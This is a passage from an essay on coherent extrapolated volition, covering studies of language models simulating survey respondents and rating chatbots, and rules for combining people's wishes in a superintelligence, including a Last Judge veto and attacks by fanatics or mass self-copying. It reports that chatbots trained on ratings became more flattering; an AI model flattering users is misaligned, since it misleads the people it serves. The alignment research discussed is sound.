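Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also had people imitate members of groups they didn't belong to. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to the imitators' than to those of the group itself. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute the resemblance to imitators to online text, which rarely identifies its author's group and, when it does name a group, is often written by outsiders. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, so its answers seldom reflect a group's unusual members.

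They expected these problems to last as long as developers trained models this way. The 2026 results fit that prediction, though they mainly measure differences between groups rather than variety within them. An AI that consulted a simulated member of each culture might therefore get outsiders' ideas of what that culture believes.

### Whether a label or a person's own record predicts better

A person's own record should gradually replace what an AI assumes from the group, as it did for Ruth. Consistent with this, Wang, Shan and Ku found that once a model had eight of a person's answers, adding 15 demographic facts reduced its error on that person's other answers by only 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other.

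The labels also made people easier to identify. In the Pew data, eight answers singled out 18% of respondents, and adding four demographic facts raised this to 90%.

Other tests had similar results. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a language model predicted customers' choices better from their own past choices than from examples that were the same for everyone. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), a model predicted where someone would go next more accurately when it had more of their location history, while age, income and similar facts added little. Shopping and travel are only loosely related to values, but *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) is more relevant because it concerns attitudes to retirement. Simulated people with only a demographic profile gave bland, very similar answers, which became more varied when the researchers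 added a real person's survey answers.

Group labels are more useful when an AI knows nothing else. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), had four language models predict individual people's survey answers. None did better than a simple lookup based on demographic groups, which was right 58.9% of the time on an American survey. On a worldwide survey of values, the models fell 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points below the lookup when they had to give a single answer. Group information was therefore useful to a simple method.

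The same three researchers got a less tidy result when they reanalysed PRISM. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher, using data from 1,309 participants who had each held at least four conversations. A pooled model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. They then added different kinds of information:

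| What they added or changed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's stated priorities, linked to features of the answers | −0.23 |
| Preferences learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's written comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

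Demographics made the predictions worse, and the person's own ratings didn't detectably improve them. People did differ consistently in what they liked, for example in how much they rewarded long answers. But most had held only about six conversations, and preferences estimated from one half of a person's conversations hardly correlated with those from the other half. Chen and colleagues found the same weak correlation in simulations even when stable differences existed.

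A builder with only a few conversations from each person may therefore do best to pool people for now. This is because the data are limited, and it is not evidence that people's values are much the same.

### Collecting values from more people

Zhang and colleagues also built Community Alignment, a larger preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM is almost entirely in English. Half of the Community Alignment participants held at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives a builder a better chance of learning what an individual wants.

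In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas in PRISM one person judged the answers to each prompt. If Fred likes a cautious answer to his question and Ruth likes a bold answer to hers, the difference may come from the questions. When ten people judge the same answers, a builder can see how much they disagree.

Both projects leave out most of the people in CEV's extrapolation base. They paid adults who were online and willing to rate chatbots, and five countries don't represent the world. A builder could correct for known gaps by giving more weight to underrepresented people, but weighting can't supply the views of groups with no members in the data.

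Collective Constitutional AI collects rules from people instead of ratings. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. They selected rules according to the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

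This shows that a company can let outsiders write the rules without getting a worse chatbot. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The researchers also had some discretion when they merged and reworded the proposals. And a rule in a constitution may not change the model's behavior much. *C3AI* noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

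### What people reward and what they would want on reflection

All these projects record what living people say or choose now. This is like recording that Fred asked for box A without estimating what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

PRISM-X gives some reason to think that the difference between people's ratings and their volition matters. Training on ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated answers with these traits higher. Many of them might not want a flatterer if they thought about it. An AI that treated the ratings as volition would give them more of what they reward in the moment, and nothing in its training data would correct this.

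None of these experiments had people learn much more or grow up further together, as CEV's definition requires. The closest evidence comes from the two years between PRISM and PRISM-X, when the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that using chatbots changed what people wanted from them very little, although people may be inclined to agree with their own words. The result is weak evidence about whether Ruth's religious beliefs would survive fifty years of study.

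Kirk and colleagues also tried a method that crudely resembles CEV's. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each participant's profile and had it play that person, hold the conversations and rank the four chatbots. As a group, the simulated people ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real people did. But a simulated person picked the same favourite as their real counterpart in only 32% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a population's wishes may be easier to predict than an individual's.

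The simulated people also favored the chatbot listed first, ranking it best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while real people only slightly preferred the last position. Better simulators exist, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim to have tested the limits of the method. But if a builder used simulated people like these to extrapolate what humanity would want, the result could depend on the order in which the AI listed the options.

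## Majorities, minorities and groups inside coherent extrapolated volition

Even if an AI knew exactly what every living person would want on reflection, many of those wishes would conflict, so its builder would have to give it a rule for combining them. That rule would determine how much a minority can block and how much a majority can impose on people who disagree.

### Numbers, strength and muddle

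Yudkowsky wanted CEV to weigh people's wishes rather than take a simple majority vote. Under his 2004 rules, a wish gains weight when more people share it, when they feel it more strongly, and when they have a more settled view behind it. It loses weight when people contradict themselves about it, which he called muddle. He thought a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

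He gave no formula, but a simple index shows how this could happen. The index is only an illustration and is not Yudkowsky's:

weight of a wish = share of people × strength × (1 − muddle)

Strength and muddle each range from 0 to 1. Suppose 60% of people would mildly like the AI to silence church bells and the call to prayer, though many of them would miss the sound. Another 10% are devout and firmly opposed.

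| | Share | Strength | Muddle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Opposition | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

The devout win, although the other side outnumbers them six to one. They don't need a vote as a religious group, which people who want cultures represented separately might have given them.

This protection weakens as the minority shrinks. Strength can't exceed 1, so 0.1% of humanity has a weight of at most 0.001, and everyone else can outweigh it even if they care very little. The builder could remove the limit on strength, but then one fanatic who cared enough could outweigh everyone else.

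The AI also needs a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous LessWrong post, thought that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant here than Kenneth Arrow's better-known one. Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Harsanyi assumed more information. Suppose that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that the AI does too, and that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then the AI's score for an outcome, apart from a constant, must be a weighted sum of people's own scores:

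U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the AI multiplies all of Fred's scores by ten, it will predict the same choices from him, but he will have ten times as much influence on the result. So "equal weight for everyone" means little until somebody fixes the scales. One convention gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1, but this favours people with few interests. If Fred cares only about bells, they account for his whole scale, while each of the hundred things Ruth cares about equally accounts for only a hundredth of hers.

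### Blocking and steering

In the 2004 rules, it is easier to oppose a wish than to build support for one. The AI needs little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, such as those in which someone releases a particular virus, but a great deal to steer humanity into a narrow range, such as one in which everybody lives in the same city. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

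This is a sensible precaution against a bad extrapolation, though its effect depends on what counts as leaving things alone. Someone could describe an end to ageing as steering humanity into a strange new condition, or as preventing billions of deaths. On the first description, a few per cent who believe that death gives life its meaning might keep everyone else mortal. The rule also suits some minorities better than others. It helps a sect that only wants its neighbours to leave it in peace, but a language with 300 elderly speakers will probably disappear unless the AI intervenes.

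Yudkowsky expected people's wishes to agree more than present politics suggests. He thought that mutual hatreds, such as any between Israelis and Palestinians or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, would cancel out, while love for everyone, such as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's, would add up. Two hatreds can cancel out if they are about the same size. But if 99% of people hated the remaining 1% and the 1% hated them back, almost nothing would cancel, and the minority would have to hope that greater knowledge and reflection removed the hatred first.

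He did not want the AI to invent agreement where none existed. It might find nothing that humanity can be said to want. He would have let it look for a coherent answer only by varying how far it extrapolated people and by trying two orders of evaluation.

People don't all have to agree for the AI to help them. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want an apple, and who may conflict if there is only one apple but not if there are two. Similarly, groups could go on disagreeing and live side by side if the AI had enough resources. But the example covers only what people want for themselves. If the first person wants nobody to eat apples, a second apple doesn't resolve the conflict.

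Yudkowsky soon made the weighing rules optional because having to compromise could have made the initial dynamic nearly impossible to replace. He thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to rewrite the whole procedure.

The change makes minorities less secure. The weighing rules let the devout keep their bells, but that gives them little protection if a large majority can first replace those rules.

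### What a layer of groups would change

A builder who worried about this might put a layer of groups between individuals and the final result, with one vote for each. Suppose 100 people belong to three groups:

| Group | People | Support for a measure | People in favour | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90% | 45 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 40% | 12 | No |
| C | 20 | 40% | 8 | No |

If the AI counts individuals, the measure has 65% support. If each group has one vote, it fails by two to one. But if the builder decides that group A is really three peoples with different dialects, each about 90% in favor, the measure passes the group vote by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind.

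The layer matters because it discards information about how each group's members are divided. A's vote is the same whether 90% or 51% of its members are in favour. If each group instead reported the division, and the AI weighted the reports by group size, the result would be 65% again, however many times the builder split A.

If each group gets one vote, whoever draws the groups has a lot of power. Suppose a builder divides 100 people into five groups of 20. A measure needs 11 supporters to win a group, so 33 people can defeat the other 67 if the builder puts 11 of them in each of three groups.

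The same problem occurs when one person is unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, and 10% confident in egoism. If there are ten equally plausible versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Someone who follows the single most probable theory would then act as an egoist.

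Some countries count votes by group as well as by person, to stop a large group from deciding everything. An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons opposed it. The Swiss can accept this partly because the cantons are old and nobody can easily redraw them before a vote. An AI's builder would draw the boundaries between cultures for the first time, perhaps knowing how each would vote.

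### A majority that votes others out

Without such a layer, how a minority is treated depends on what the majority turns out to want. The selfish 80% whom Yudkowsky imagined might exclude the other 20%, or ensure that they grew up selfish too. In another of his examples, the 80% pass a rule that anyone with computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. These beings have no vote, and the rule harms the voters only in that some of them care about fairness.

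The weighing rules could prevent some of this. If the 80% see no reason to forbid the torture, the strength of their preference might be 0.1, which gives them a weight of 0.08. If the other 20% are horrified, at a strength of 0.9, their weight is 0.18, and they outweigh the majority. Arbital considers a harder case, in which 90% of people would enjoy being "God-Emperors" over artificial people so much that they outweigh even a strongly opposed minority. Counting strength can therefore protect people from an indifferent majority, but not from one that wants power over them strongly enough. Arbital would let the project's contributors veto such a result, which helps the minority only if the contributors agree with them.

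Christian Rovner, who sent Yudkowsky questions about CEV, was uneasy that it didn't rule out the 80% scenario. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what counts as an inalienable right only from people, because nobody has recorded it anywhere else. If most people would not recognise a right even on reflection, a programmer who wrote it in would be giving a minority's opinion power over everyone. The imaginary al-Qaeda programmers could use the same excuse to write in their own list of rights.

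Yudkowsky expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. If each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, the whole list would have less than a 3% chance. This is a good reason not to write a long list, but a weaker objection to a single rule that nobody may lose their vote, because people can help correct other mistakes only while they have a vote. Germany's 1949 constitution similarly lets parliament amend most of its provisions, but not remove the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy.

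Yudkowsky advised that an initial dynamic should not start with irreversible steps. Excluding people could easily become irreversible, so his advice gives some support to a rule against exclusion. The rule would still impose on the majority, though only slightly.

### Starting from individuals instead

Rovner suggested that a minority's idea of its rights could be binding only on its own members. Yudkowsky answered that this was already a choice to let each individual's volition govern separately. That would protect minorities more directly than any voting rule, since no majority could outvote anyone. Yudkowsky thought humanity might end up with something like it, but he did not want to start there, because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back.

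He told Rovner that he would have recommended the individual procedure if the change had been possible only in the other direction. His choice therefore came from caution, not from a belief that majorities have a right to rule.

But leaving a collective procedure might not be so easy. Changing to an individual procedure requires enough people to give up their power over others, and a majority that gains from that power may never do so. People under an individual procedure could also agree to pool their resources. If 95% of humanity did, they would have most of what a collective procedure offers. They could not force the other 5% to join, which a libertarian would count in the arrangement's favor.

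Yudkowsky asked whether critics were sure they didn't want a "tyranny of the 95% majority". Some people cannot ask for help that others think they need. For example, an AI that extrapolated a man with Alzheimer's disease entirely on his own might find that he no longer had the complexity to want what others would call rescue. Yudkowsky also hesitated to abolish every effect people have on one another without consent, because he thought much of human nature depends on such effects. He accepted that he might later find himself among the 5% whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism, and regret what he had done.

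The strongest reason to start with a collective procedure may be that it would better protect beings who have no say in either procedure. Someone who wants to create conscious beings and torture them would need majority support under a collective procedure, but would need nobody's support if each person had a private domain that no one else could touch.

### The Last Judge and the generic human

Yudkowsky answered Rovner's remaining worries with the Last Judge, the person who would look at the predicted result and say only yes or no. Nothing would happen until the judge said yes, so a threatened minority would have one more chance of being protected. Arbital suggests that the judge could be kept from doing anything else by sitting in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing more about the result.

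The judge's veto protects a minority only if the judge notices the threat and thinks it serious enough. The judge has to approve or reject a whole future, which might be wonderful for billions of people and terrible for a few thousand. Rejecting it would rescue the few thousand, but everyone else would lose what the AI would have done for them, and less careful teams would go on building their own AIs.

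If the result was bad enough to reject, Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try a different starting point. His suggestions included "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, and an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse, unusually nice people.

A single generic human contains no minorities to outvote, so Ruth and her wish for her church to survive her would both be left out. Someone would also have to decide which traits are generic, and a team that had studied only Americans might include the American habit of offering nearly half the money in the ultimatum game. The problem with the nice civilisation is that the programmers would have to define niceness themselves, which is close to what Yudkowsky called taking over the world by proxy when others proposed it.

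### A parliament of delegates

Arbital suggests another way to give minorities influence, which it takes from Nick Bostrom's work on moral uncertainty. Bostrom proposed that a person who can't decide between moral theories should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems. Newberry and Ord set out his idea in detail. In CEV, the delegates would represent people's extrapolated volitions instead of theories:

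1. Each person gets the same number of delegates.
2. The delegates bargain, trade votes and look for compromises.
3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the result, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The false belief in the third step gives the majority a reason to bargain. Suppose 90 delegates want to flood a valley, and the other 10 represent the people who live in it. The parliament must also choose a site for a port. The table shows how much each delegate values winning on each question:

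| | Valley | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 | 1 | 10 |
| Each of the 10 | 20 | 1 |

Without a deal, each of the 90 expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, and each of the valley's 10 delegates expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. If the 90 agreed to spare the valley in return for the valley delegates' votes on the port, both sides would gain: the 90 would get 10 each, and the valley's delegates would get 20 each. Under ordinary majority rule, the 90 would win both questions and get 11 each, so they would have no reason to offer a deal.

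According to Arbital, the model would probably protect animals in the same way. In a world with a superintelligence, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that cared a great deal about them could bargain for their safety.

The model has a technical fault. Newberry and Ord show that when delegates vote on one question at a time, three equal blocs can lead the parliament to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can't happen if the delegates settle everything in a single vote, but then they have to bargain over every possible future at once.

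### Cederborg's objection

The lottery gives influence to anyone who cares strongly, whatever they care about. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagined a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates have a few votes, and everyone believes those votes have some chance of winning.

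Yudkowsky restated the objection with numbers in a note that he added to Arbital's article. Suppose 1% of people would use the future to hurt everyone else, and suppose they could cause a loss of 100 with the same resources that others would use to produce a gain of 1. If talks fail, the delegates expect the lottery to pick one person's wishes at random. To everyone outside the 1%, that is worth:

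0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

The other 99% would be better off with nothing at all, which is worth 0. The 1% can therefore demand that the AI use all the world's resources as they like, in return for not hurting anyone, and the 99% should accept.

More generally, if the fanatics are a share s of the population and can cause a loss of L, everyone else's position is worse than nothing when L is greater than (1 − s)/s:

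| Fanatics' share of the population | Loss must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested that the problem would appear even with five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. This case is the first row of the table, so the problem appears if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

A superintelligence could make L extremely large. In Cederborg's example, it creates vast numbers of minds that a heretic will care about as much as possible, then torments them for longer than the universe has existed. He calls this the lesser punishment, because the AI could think of something far worse. If the worst outcome scores −1,000,000 and the fanatics are 1% of the population, the lottery has an expected value of about −10,000 for everyone else, so they would prefer a certain −5,000.

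The fanatics must want the bargain too. If they value every unit of suffering equally, they would prefer the lottery to a guaranteed −5,000. There would then be no deal, and the 99% would vote for what they wanted and win, because the lottery never takes place. The danger comes from fanatics who find a guaranteed lesser punishment nearly as satisfying as the maximum. Cederborg's story assumes the fanatics are like this, which is plausible for people who mainly want to see heretics punished.

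Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for negotiation. On his forum profile, Cederborg adds that nobody had noticed the problem for over a decade. Bostrom published the parliamentary model in 2009, but Arbital didn't apply it to CEV until 2016.

Removing the lottery would bring back the original problem, since any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg instead proposed that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI taking it into account. Everyone would have the same protection, so the fanatics could no longer gain bargaining power by threatening the heretics.

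This is similar to ignoring what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences, and it has some of the same problems. An inquisitor may say, and believe, that he burns heretics out of concern for their souls, so somebody has to decide what counts as concern. A preference can also ruin Steve's life without being about him, since the people who want to flood the valley may never have heard of him. The rule covers only people in the AI's starting population, so it doesn't protect beings whom somebody creates for the pleasure of torturing them.

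Cederborg concluded more broadly that nobody should want an AI that simply does what a group wants, because billions of other people would then decide which preferences the AI adopted about Steve. His example does not establish this for every version of CEV. Extrapolation might remove the fanatics' wish to punish, and the weighing rules that cap strength would leave 1% of humanity with very little influence. But the example does show that a rule designed to protect minorities can give a small minority power over everyone else.

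A builder could keep the bargaining but change what happens if it fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat disputes between moral theories as bargaining problems, where results often depend on what each side would get without an agreement. If the AI simply shut down when bargaining failed, the worst the fanatics could threaten would be a world without it. But people who are already rich and safe would have less to lose than the poor, so they could demand more. Giving everyone an equal share of resources and no power over anyone else would remove both the fanatics' threat and the advantage of the rich. The builder would then have chosen an individual procedure for when bargaining fails, and would have to decide what belongs to whom.

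### People who copy themselves

All these rules assume that the AI can count people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described how someone could exploit this assumption. Suppose a villain learns that a rival project will run CEV next week and give every human an equal say. He can already scan his brain and run it as a computer program, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. The other eight billion people are left with about 0.8% of the votes.

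He can store a trillion copies in little more space than one, because identical files compress well. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each a slightly different experience before storing it. A fanatic who wanted to reach the 1% in Yudkowsky's version of Cederborg's objection would need only about 81 million copies.

This works in the same way as splitting group A into three. With groups, the AI can escape the problem by ignoring their borders and counting individuals, but it has no smaller unit to fall back on if the individuals themselves can divide. The possible remedies all have drawbacks:

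- *Count only people alive before a certain date.* This excludes the copies, but also any children born later. Someone would have to choose the date, and each choice would favour the families and peoples who had grown fastest before it.
- *Give similar minds less weight.* A trillion near-identical villains would then count for little more than one. But ordinary people who resemble their neighbours would also lose influence, while eccentrics gained it.
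- *Count everyone who could have existed.* Copying would add nothing, since the possible copies of other people would count too. But the AI would need a definition of a possible human mind, and a builder could shape the result by choosing the definition.
- *Make copies share the original's vote.* This seems fair on the day of copying. It seems less fair after fifty years, when two copies may have different spouses, beliefs and friends.

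The last difficulty would arise even if nobody meant any harm. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected that people could copy brain emulations cheaply and that the copies would then diverge. Identical twins also start from one fertilised egg, and nobody thinks they should have half a vote each. If the AI likewise gives each long-separated copy a full vote, patient people can multiply their influence by copying themselves early enough. Otherwise, it will deny an equal vote to people who differ from one another as much as twins do.
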